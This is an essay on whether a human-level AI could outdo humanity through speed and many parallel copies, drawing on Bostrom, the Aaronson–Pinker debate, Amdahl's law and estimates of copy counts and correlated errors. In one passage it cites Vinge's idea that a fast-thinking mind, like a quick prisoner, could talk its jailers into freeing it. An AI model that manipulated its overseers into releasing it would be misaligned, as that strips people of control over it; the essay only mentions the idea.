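A tireless clerk who finished today would have started during the last Ice Age. If the clerk slipped once in every thousand steps, the work would contain a billion errors. Doing every step three times and taking the majority answer could still leave about three million. If the slips were independent, nine repetitions would bring the expected number of errors below one, but the job would then take about 285,000 years. People can therefore carry out the computation reliably in principle, but no individual could finish it, and the notes would contain billions of intermediate results.

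Computability theory covers whether a machine would ever finish a computation, but not how long it would take. Computational complexity is the study of how much work a problem needs. *Book Review and Highlights* (2014), a Slate Star Codex blog review of a book by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, sums up its message as "you can't have this information without doing the full amount of work". A universal machine can do that work, but it still needs the time to do it.

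Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a claim similar to Deutsch's in response to LeCun, who had called general intelligence nonsense and cited people's weakness at chess. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* quotes Hassabis as saying that brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines", which could in theory learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". The claim is reasonable with those conditions. But a person has one lifetime and can keep only a few things in mind at once, so two minds that both fit Hassabis's description may learn very different amounts.

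Nobody does a trillion steps by hand, because people built computers, and Deutsch similarly thinks that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That depends on their being able to invent the tools. *Notes on The Beginning of Infinity* (2016) describes a hypothetical parallel Earth with more lead in the air, where people are intelligent enough to begin modern science but never conceive of the computer. More paper would not make up for the missing idea. Humans on the real Earth did invent the computer, but nobody knows whether there are other obstacles of this kind ahead.

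### Three forms of superintelligence and two kinds of reach

In 1998, another member of an online mailing list asked the philosopher Nick Bostrom whether a superintelligence could achieve anything that billions of humans with enough time and resources could not. In his reply, *Re* (Bostrom, 1998), he accepted that in principle it could not, because humans could simulate the superintelligence one step at a time if it was a computable process. But in practice, he wrote, its processing power might be so great that it would be least misleading to call it qualitatively superior.

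Bostrom also thought that a gifted child from ancient Rome who grew up today could do what modern people do, because the Romans lacked knowledge, not raw ability. But he thought no amount of education would make a person of today the equal of a superintelligence. The Roman example also bears on the second premise, which is about discovery. Such a child could have learned calculus from a teacher, yet no Roman invented it. Understanding a discovery once somebody explains it is much easier than making it, and Deutsch's thesis is most convincing about understanding.

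Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms that a superior intellect could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that divide into parts.
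- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, though it need not be faster. Bostrom compares the difference to that between humans and other animals.

The first two need no ability that a human lacks. A machine could match a person exactly at every task, as the first premise of the equivalence argument requires, and still be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if it ran fast enough.

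The forms also suit different work. In the reading guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, a person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. The travelling salesman problem better illustrates quality, since a mind that devised the 1962 method would gain far more than one that checked routes a thousand times faster. That advantage would last only until somebody published the method, because ordinary minds could then use it too.

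Bostrom defines a system's direct reach as the tasks it can do as it stands. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do by first building something more capable. A fast mind could use its extra time to design a better mind, and a large organisation could also design one, so each form could eventually lead to the others. He therefore concludes that the three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach. Humans would have that indirect reach too if they could eventually build any of the three.

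Equal indirect reach doesn't mean equal results by any particular date. Suppose that a discovery takes w hours of thought by one human-level mind, and that the work can't be divided. A mind that runs s times as fast as a human will have made it after T hours if

w ≤ s × T.

If T can be as large as you like, every discovery satisfies this condition whatever the value of s, so a slow mind and a fast one have the same reach in principle. At any fixed T, the fast mind has made every discovery that the slow one has, and possibly many more. Take a discovery that needs a million hours. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would take 500 years over it. A mind a hundred times faster, working the same hours, would take five. (The formula counts only thinking. An experiment that takes a year takes a year for both.)

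Some results are also useless if they come late. A treatment that doctors discover in 2080 can't save a patient who dies in 2030, even though humans were always capable of discovering it.

### The regress

If building a better machine counts as something humans can do, comparing people with AI becomes meaningless, because humans could match a superintelligence by building one. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by giving the human group in their definition only ten years and the technology of 2010, which they note would not be enough to build a superintelligence first. They add that the machine should also do the same tasks perhaps ten times faster than the group, or more.

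Under another possible definition, a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to what it can do. This avoids choosing a year, but it could set the bar much higher. If people working with an AI keep achieving more than the AI alone, the AI fails the test even if it far surpasses people working without it.

Deutsch's argument has the same regress. He says people can match a faster mind because they can use the computer that makes it fast. That is a good reason to think no mind would stay ahead of us forever. But it assumes that somebody has already built the fast computer, so it can't also show that building one would make no difference. Similarly, the fact that people with cars can travel as fast as cars doesn't show that cars add nothing to human abilities, because the cars are what let people travel that fast.

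To make a fair comparison, we have to settle the date, the number of people on the human side and the tools they may use. Different choices suit different purposes. Genewein and colleagues chose 2010 to distinguish superintelligence from anything humans had at that time. Someone who wants to know what a new AI system adds should let the people use everything else that exists when it arrives, including older AI.

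### The question to ask instead

Once those choices are made, the question about the first AGI is what this system can achieve by this date that humans would not achieve without it.

"This system" means the whole operation, including how fast the AI runs, how many copies there are and how much its owner spends on them. Suppose a laboratory's human-level AI finds a better battery material in 2030 that chemists would otherwise have found in 2045. Under the original wording, the AI has done nothing that humans can't do, but under the new wording it has given the world the material fifteen years early. Economists could try to put a value on those years.

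"Would not" is deliberately weaker than "could not". People leave much undone because it is dull or expensive, or because no single profession covers it. Anyone could have found Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's in the published literature. A machine that did only this kind of work would never exceed human ability, but it would still produce results that we would otherwise lack.

A test for AGI proposed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, illustrates the difference between what is possible in principle and what gets done in time. In the test, a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity, a problem that has defeated physicists for decades, and can explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing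 evidence of general intelligence. GPT-8 would then be a universal explainer with the same range as a human, and physicists could learn the theory from it, but it would have made one of the greatest discoveries in physics before any human did.

The new question is harder to answer than the old one, because nobody can observe what people would have done without the machine. The best available evidence is indirect, such as how long a problem had been open, how many capable people had worked on it and whether anyone was close to solving it. Sometimes that evidence will support the equivalence argument. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* notes that Watson and Crick were racing other scientists to find the structure of DNA, and thinks anyone with the right tools would have found it within a few months. By this measure, their contribution was to bring the discovery forward by a few months,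 however important it was.

The same applies to an AI with close rivals. If a competing laboratory's model would have found the battery material a month later, the first model brought the discovery forward by a month, although AI as a whole brought it forward by fifteen years. Whether "humans without it" may use the rival's model therefore depends on what we want to measure. The comparison has to exclude every system of that kind if we want to know what AGI adds to the world, but include the rivals if we want to know what one owner gains by having it first.

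## Speed: one human-level mind that thinks faster

A single copy of an AI could match one person's abilities exactly and differ from that person only in how fast it thinks. If it does a thousand days of human thinking in one day, its speed-up is 1,000. This AI fully satisfies the first premise of the equivalence argument, and it is also what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence. How much sooner it would discover things depends on the problem and on how much of the work is thinking.

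### Einstein a thousand times faster

In June 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated the possibility of such a machine with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. GPT-3 was then the best-known language model, and Pinker thought people were reading too much into its successes. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, he tied intelligence to particular goals and environments, so he expected gadgets to keep improving but didn't expect a machine with a general ability to solve problems.

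Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation and thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. The real Einstein took about ten years to get from the first to the second, and a thousandth of that is a little under four days. In a year, the AI would have the thoughts that Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak.

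The example doesn't require a new kind of mind. If thinking is a form of computation, a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein's brain would be enough. Aaronson did not expect anyone to build AI that way. He chose a copy of a real person so that nobody could object that such a mind was impossible. He also acknowledged that the simulated Einstein would have to wait for ordinary physicists to run any experiments it proposed. Because it would think a thousand times faster than a human, a month-long experiment would seem to it to last 83 years.

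Pinker first replied that AI was not heading in this direction, which Aaronson had already more or less granted. He then said that Einstein was not brilliant in many areas, and thought little of Einstein's quantum physics and of his view in the early 1950s that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. A machine that produced such opinions in seconds would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent. That is a fair objection to the word "superintelligent", but it doesn't affect what the machine would do for physics. Mateus Araújo, who commented on the debate, said that finding both theories of relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him.

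### Why a constant factor can be small or large

Pinker also objected that speed itself would help little, because the number of possible theories must grow exponentially with their complexity. Searching them a thousand times faster, he argued, would make no more difference than "a rounding error". A scientist has to look in the tiny region where true theories are likely to be, and finding that region takes quality of thought.

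He is right about blind search. If each theory is a string of n binary digits, there are 2ⁿ possible theories. A search that runs 1,000 times faster covers 1,000 times as many theories in the same time. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, that lets it handle theories only about ten digits longer, which is little more than the eight digits a computer normally needs to store one letter. A faster computer helped just as little with checking every route in the travelling salesman problem.

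Aaronson answered that Pinker had changed the thought experiment. The original experiment started with a mind as good as Einstein's at finding shortcuts through the space of theories, then sped it up. This answer works because Einstein finished his search, so we know roughly how long it took, and a thousandth of that time is a few days however large the space is. Pinker's argument would also rule out human science, since a blind search at human speed would never have reached relativity either.

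A weaker version of the objection still stands, which is that the fast mind might not get much further after its early successes. Suppose that each new discovery in a field takes ten times as much thought as the one before. In any given period, a mind with a speed-up of 1,000 then makes only three more discoveries than the same mind at normal speed. If each discovery takes only twice as much thought as the last, the lead is ten. Nobody knows the rate for physics. Even three extra discoveries could matter a lot, since one of them could be as important as nuclear fission. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues that people who cite computational complexity as a limit on AI ignore constant factors and how much a slight intellectual advantage can sometimes win.

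Einstein's career gives some support to the pessimists. He spent about thirty years looking for a unified field theory without finding one, and his sped-up copy would get through those thirty years in eleven days. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in the comments that a sped-up Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but that nobody could be confident about how much more would have followed. Aaronson accepted that a thousand years of Einstein might yield little more than the historical Einstein did, though he considered this a radical view and not a sensible default. Davis's doubt seems reasonable, but even on his account a mind of human ability might do ten years of physics in a week.

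Araújo argued that the machine need not have waited until 1904. Special relativity builds on Newtonian mechanics and classical electromagnetism, which he dates to 1862, so a fast enough mind could have found it 43 years early. General relativity might have come 53 years early, if the machine had also worked out the geometry. This argument relies partly on hindsight, because in 1862 the new theory of electromagnetism was one among several, and few physicists would have thought of rebuilding space and time around it. But some of the evidence for general relativity already existed. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. General relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915, so that evidence had been available for 56 years before anyone thought of the theory.

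In Aaronson's second post on the debate, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but no single technology could provide. He added that we will of course meet machines that are faster than humans. That is a large concession here, because speed is the fast Einstein's only superhuman power.

### A fast dog, a dull scientist and a locked room

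Speeding up a mind only gives it more of the thinking it can already do. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". It presumably would not. Vinge called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that are more than fast.

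The dog example supports the equivalence argument's second premise, that a fast mind can in principle reach only what it could also have reached slowly. But a human-level mind would still gain something from speed. People with ordinary human brains discovered calculus after a very long time, whereas a dog would not discover it at any speed. Vinge also thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He wrote that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than their jailers would surely come up with advice that happened to set them free. The prisoner could do ten years of planning in about five minutes of the jailers' time.

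Davis proposed a harder case, because it involves a human. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910, who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, sped up a thousand times. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs, although the man's IQ might have been no lower than Einstein's. This is a problem for anyone who assumes that speed alone makes a typical mind great. But most research doesn't produce great breakthroughs. People also need to check old results, write software and compare literatures that nobody has compared, and the sped-up scientist could do a lifetime of that work in a month.

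More practice might not make him a better scientist, either. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala reviews research on how people become experts and finds that they need feedback as well as practice. In one list, chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists do not. In some fields experienced people are hardly better than novices, because they rarely find out whether they were right. A fast mind could get a century of chess experience in weeks by playing against itself, but to learn from parole decisions it would have to wait years to see who reoffended.

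The writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 New Yorker essay against the idea that an AI could keep improving its own design. Running an AI as capable as an average human programmer at a hundred times human speed for a year, he wrote, would be like locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with nothing to do but one programming task. The comparison makes it hard to believe that the AI would produce anything brilliant.

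cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, replies that Chiang treats the machine too much like a person. Nobody can attach a second brain to their own, but developers can give an AI more computing power and get a better one. They might be right about that, but the reply changes the subject, since Chiang's programmer stays average and only gets faster.

A better reply is that the limits in Chiang's example come mostly from the room. Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines a chamber from the anime series Dragon Ball Z, in which people live through a year while one day passes outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few good uses for it. The people inside can't order a spare part, run a clinical trial or ask a colleague whether their idea is crazy, and they come out a year older. A brain emulation that ran 365 times faster than a person would have few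 of these problems. It could use the internet, though a page that loads in one second would seem to take about six minutes. While it waited, it could work on something else or slow itself down, and it would not age. Gwern suspects that people who think speed is worth little are picturing the chamber.

An average programmer who thought a hundred times faster would give an employer a century of programming in a year, though this doesn't show that such a programmer would invent a better AI in that century of work. A defender of the equivalence argument can reply that a hundred ordinary programmers would also do a century of programming in a year.

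### Work that extra people cannot shorten

A hundred people can do a century of work in a year only if the work can be divided between them. Often it can't, because each step depends on the result of the last. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity must involve curved geometry, so he had to learn the mathematics of curved spaces. He completed the equations of general relativity in November 1915. A thousand extra physicists could not have started on those equations in 1907, because nobody yet knew they would involve curvature.

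Let W be the total thinking that a project needs, measured in years of one person's time, and let D be its longest chain of steps that must follow one another. If n minds work on the project, each with a speed-up of s, it takes at least

D/s years, and also at least W/(n × s) years.

Extra minds reduce only the second number, whereas speed reduces both. Suppose a project needs 100 years of thought, including one chain of 20 years:

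| Who does the thinking | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|
| One person | 100 years |
| Five people | 20 years |
| A thousand people | 20 years |
| One mind with a speed-up of 100 | 1 year |

Computers face the same restriction. If a job splits easily, such as guessing a password, 365 cheap machines can do in a day what one does in a year. Gwern notes that other problems appear hard to split, such as solving linear programmes exactly, which businesses do to find the cheapest way to run a factory or a delivery network. But good approximate methods usually exist for these problems, and a slightly better answer may not be worth the wait. Researchers take similar shortcuts. Several teams can each guess the result of an early step and start on the next one, which wastes some of their work but saves time.

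When work divides easily, one fast mind adds very little. A mind sped up 1,000 times and running around the clock would do the thinking of about 4,400 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. The world has roughly nine million researchers, so this would add about 0.05% to their total hours. For this kind of work, the equivalence argument's point about headcount is strong, as long as only one copy runs.

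### How fast current models are

Aaronson's factor of a thousand was invented for the sake of argument. Real language models produce text in tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Companies that sell access to large models typically deliver something like 50 to 200 tokens a second to each user, and some models on specialised chips have exceeded 1,000. Adults read silently at about 240 words a minute, and type at perhaps 50. With these rough figures, a text as long as a novel would take:

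| Reader or writer | Words a minute | Time for 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 50 | 33 hours |
| Person reading | 240 | 7 hours |
| Model at 50 tokens a second | 2,250 | 44 minutes |
| Model at 200 tokens a second | 9,000 | 11 minutes |
| Model at 1,000 tokens a second | 45,000 | 2 minutes |

An ordinary commercial model therefore writes about 10 to 40 times as fast as people read, and 45 to 180 times as fast as they type. Few people can compose a novel as fast as they can type it, so the model's advantage in writing is larger than the table shows.

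However, a model that writes much faster than a person may not finish work that much faster. It may write thousands of words of reasoning before giving a short answer to a question an expert could answer at a glance. If it needs ten times as many steps as a person to solve a problem, it loses most of its speed advantage. It may also have to wait for a program to run, or start again after a mistake. The speed-up on finished work is the one that matters, and it differs from task to task.

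### Amdahl's law

Pinker's last objection was that faster scientists would still have to wait for data. Thinking faster would not speed up particle accelerators, space probes or clinical trials, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Aaronson had already said that his Einstein would have to wait for experiments, so they disagreed only about how much the waiting matters.

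A formula from computer engineering helps to answer that. Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and s the speed-up. If the project used to take one year, the thinking now takes p/s of a year, and everything else still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore goes faster by a factor of

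S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If thinking takes 70% of a project's time and becomes 1,000 times faster, the project goes only about 3.3 times faster, because the remaining 30% is a bottleneck that faster thinking does not shorten. If thinking takes 99.9% of the time, the project goes about 500 times faster.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up of 10 | Speed-up of 1,000 | Infinite speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
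| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the 70% row, a speed-up of 10 gives most of the possible gain, and making the mind another hundred times faster adds little. Whether Aaronson's factor of a thousand is realistic therefore matters little for projects like that, though it matters a great deal for a mathematician who does nothing but think.

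Pinker is therefore right that science would not go a thousand times faster. But a gain of 3.3 is still large. If it applied to all of science, a century of progress would take about 30 years, and the AI would not have had a single thought beyond human ability. (One fast mind could not do this for all of science, but it could for its own projects.)

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyses about 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI, offers some evidence on the size of p. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists spend 28.6% of their research time gathering data. If this were the only part that faster thinking could not shorten, p would be about 0.71 and the gain could not exceed 3.5. But some data gathering happens entirely on computers, and the share varies widely between fields. In the study's economic scenarios,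 research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's current abilities, and rises 15- to 16-fold if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. These results depend on the study's assumptions and are not presented as forecasts.

### Experiments and tools as the limit

George3d6 argued that tools and resources limit progress more than minds do, and Kevin Kelly calls the opposite belief "thinkism". They have good examples. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after trials. Designing the vaccine instantly would have shortened those eleven months by about one percent. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012, after building a 27-kilometre collider.

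But earlier thinking often determines how long the later steps take. Moderna could work so quickly because scientists had spent years studying related viruses, and a faster mind might have shortened those years. Engineers also have to design a collider before anyone can dig the tunnel. So even when progress seems limited by "tools, not minds", the limit is partly how long the earlier thinking took. Still, no amount of thought can make concrete set instantly or a trial patient's immune system respond sooner.

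The best recent evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection. This is what Amdahl's law predicts when scientists can generate ideas faster but can't run experiments any faster.

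The survey's participants came from online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI, and it recorded scientists' impressions of a growing backlog without measuring the backlog itself. The present gains are also small compared with those in the thought experiments. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that those who save time save just under seven hours a week on average. If they work 40 hours, they now do 40 hours of work in 33, a speedup of about 1.2 times, but 46% of them spend more than a quarter of the saved time verifying the AI's output.

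Results are harder to check in some fields than in others. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Hall that formal rules can settle whether a proof is correct, whereas somebody has to make a protein in a laboratory to see whether it does what a model predicted. Robots could speed that up, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, said automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate. A fast human-level mind would therefore help mathematics much sooner than medicine.

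The usual reply to the bottleneck objection is that better thinking leads to better experiments. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing past results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could match. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 explanations is true. Testing them one by one takes about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment ruled out half of the remaining explanations, ten would be enough. Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so evenly, but a scientist who had a year to think about each one would probably need fewer of them than a scientist who had an afternoon.

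We can add this to Amdahl's law. If extra thinking cuts the time spent on experiments by a factor of k, the gain becomes

S = 1/((1 − p)/k + p/s).

With p = 0.7, s = 1,000 and k = 3, the gain rises from 3.3 to about 10. Avoiding two experiments out of three would therefore speed up the work far more than thinking even faster would. It is unclear how large k could be. It might be close to 1 in a field where scientists already choose their experiments well, or where regulators require a trial of fixed length.

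Choosing what to test also takes effort. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that when reasoning becomes abundant, scientists and their AI systems have to decide which ideas deserve further work, given how plausible they are, what a test costs and how much its result would reduce uncertainty. A long backlog of ideas is useful only to someone who can rank it well. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists reported more insights from across different fields, but also a tilt towards safer questions. So far, there is little sign that the extra thinking is going into bolder or better-chosen experiments.

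## Parallel copies: many human-level minds at once

A single human-level AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would add only about 0.05% to the hours the world's researchers work. Its owner could add far more by running more copies. Suppose each copy has exactly the abilities of one capable person and thinks at that person's speed. This AI meets the equivalence argument's first premise, so any advantage it has must come from how many copies run and how well they work together.

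### How many copies could run

Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy for a day, so the chips that trained it can afterwards run many copies. If training took C operations and each copy needs r operations a second, the same amount of computation is enough for

C/r seconds of work.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumed that training a human-level AI would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. With as much computation as training took, the developer could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. If the copies never slept, they would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees.

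The arithmetic is correct, but the result is only as reliable as the two assumptions. Karnofsky took them from a framework for forecasting AI that he describes as a "bounding exercise", and his figure for the computation needed to run a copy is a tenth of the framework's central estimate. If a copy needed a hundred times as much computation as he assumed, the developer could run three million copies for a year.

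Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay, gives a smaller number. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The two estimates are closer than they look, because three million copies at fifty times human speed do as much thinking as 150 million at human speed. (Amodei is describing a machine more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most fields, so only the count is relevant to a human-level AI.)

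*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, relies less on guesses about future machines. It estimates that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens, so by that measure GPT-5's output would match the thinking of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which would make the same output equal to the work of between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate counts only work that GPT-5 could do, which in 2025 excluded much of what people do.

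All these estimates depend on running costs. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, points out that the world would at first be virtually unchanged if each copy were very expensive. If copies were not so expensive, seven million that could do research would add nearly 80% to the world's nine million researchers, so comparing them with all eight billion humans is misleading.

### Many attempts at one problem

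The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that they all fail. Take a problem that a capable person has one chance in a thousand of solving in a year. One copy will almost certainly fail. With a thousand copies, the chance that somebody solves it that year is 63%, and with five thousand it is 99%. A person working alone, with the same chance every year, would need about 700 years to have an even chance.

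Each of the five thousand copies does only what a person could have done, so the equivalence argument's second premise still holds if it is about what is possible in principle. But the owner gets an answer within a year that no single person could count on finding in a lifetime.

When p is zero, the formula gives no chance of success, even with a million attempts. Deutsch would say that no explicable problem is beyond a human-level mind. Even if he is right, p could be too small to matter in practice. If p were one in a trillion, a million copies would have about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

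Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. That is easy for a proof that a computer can verify or a program that must pass a set of tests, but hard for a theory about the causes of the First World War. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the others. Five thousand attempts would produce about five right answers and fifty wrong ones that look just as good. More copies would not help, because right and wrong answers would increase in the same proportion.

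When their answers can't be checked, the copies could vote, but voting only identifies their most common answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as the number of samples from one model grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A thousand copies will almost certainly vote for the wrong answer, even though a single copy has a 40% chance of being right.

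*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with fifteen different models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The questions were multiple choice, so a few of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, but a reliable way to pick out the right answer would still have gotten many more questions right than the vote did.

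### When copies share the same blind spots

The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that one copy's failure tells us nothing about whether the next will fail. Copies of the same model have the same training, so they may all lack the same idea. A success rate of one in a thousand could mean that each copy has a small chance on every problem. It could also mean that each copy has one chance in a hundred on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest. The two cases look the same to someone who runs one copy, but they diverge as the number grows:

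| Attempts at each problem | Share solved if every problem has p = 0.001 | Share solved if a tenth have p = 0.01 and the rest have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10% |

Statisticians have a standard measure of this effect for votes and averages. If N estimates all have errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), they are worth only as much as

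N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is zero, the result is N. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent ones, and a million are worth hardly any more than that, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

Measured correlations have been much higher than 0.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, so by the formula even a million answers would be worth about 1.1 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was about 0.59, which raises the limit only to 1.7. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had copies of a model play the cooperative card game Hanabi and checked how often all three observers misjudged a teammate. If each observer were independently wrong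 20% of the time, for example, all three would be wrong together 0.8% of the time. The copies failed together far more often than their actual error rates would predict if their errors were independent, and reading the same transcript explained only part of the difference.

Discussion may not help either. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had up to thirty copies answer questions independently and then revise their answers over two rounds after seeing one another's. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty copies produced about as much variety as a single one. On mathematics problems with open answers, thirty copies that debated produced the equivalent of about 1.8 different answers, compared with about 6 when they reconsidered without seeing one another's work. Mixing different models reduced the problem. The models were mostly small, and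 the measure counts variety rather than success, so a team that agreed on the right answer would still score low.

Copies that read the same evidence also share its errors. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) separates errors in the evidence from errors in how a model reads it, and shows that adding agents can average out only the reading errors they don't share. Ten thousand copies carefully reading one flawed clinical trial therefore provide less evidence than ten thousand trials would.

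A thousand copies of Einstein might all spend thirty years on the same unified field theory. A thousand physicists also share blind spots, especially if they learned from the same textbooks, but they grew up in different places and disagree about which problems matter. This is a good reason not to count copies as separate people, but shared blind spots limit votes and averages much more than searches. When someone can check the answers, one unusual attempt that succeeds is enough, and an owner can encourage unusual attempts by giving the copies different starting points or using several models.

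### Dividing the work and copying what a worker has learned

Workers on a large project normally each do a different part of the job. Extra copies can't shorten a series of steps that must be done in order, but in many jobs these series are short. The work in Swanson's method of looking for overlooked connections in published research can be divided almost perfectly among copies. If a thousand copies checked every pair of specialities in a set of a thousand, each copy would have only about 500 pairs to check.

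Some laboratories already use AI in roughly this way. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research in which thousands of agents (running copies of a model that can use tools and carry out a task in many steps) searched data from millions of brain cells. The agents found promising leads for research into diseases such as Alzheimer's. Biologists still have to test the leads, so this kind of work also adds to the backlog of untested ideas.

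An equally large group of people would also have the advantages described so far, but people can't duplicate a trained colleague. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI's owner can copy its memory as well as its program. Suppose that one copy spends a month learning how a company's software works. The owner can then save its state and start a thousand copies that all remember that month. A thousand new employees would have to spend a month each, or 83 years of working time altogether. The owner can also pause the copies when they have no work and restart them later with their memories intact.

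Copies can keep learning after they separate. People mostly share what they know through speech and writing, which is slow and loses a lot of information. Copies of one model can exchange complete records of what they did, or even combine the numerical adjustments that each one's experience would make to the model. This sharing spreads bad habits as efficiently as good ones. Genewein and colleagues also caution that watching a record of someone else's decisions does not always teach an agent how to make good decisions itself.

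It is less clear whether identical copies gain much from specialising. Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to many people working at once and to differences in what people are good at. They consider it an open question how far copies of one language model can benefit from such differences in skill. In present systems, specialisation often means little more than giving each copy different instructions, and most of the gain comes from working in parallel.

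Copies would still have an advantage in communication. A thousand workers form almost half a million pairs who might need to talk, which is one reason companies have layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee and so need far fewer layers. Someone would still have to decide what to do with a thousand conflicting reports.

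### How quickly the returns diminish

A simple model covers all these losses with one number. Let the output of N copies, measured against the output of one, be

N^λ,

where λ (lambda) is normally between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of copies doubles the output. If λ is 0, extra copies add nothing. At λ = 0.5, four copies do twice the work of one, and a million do a thousand times as much, so 99.9% of their effort goes into duplication, coordination and dead ends.

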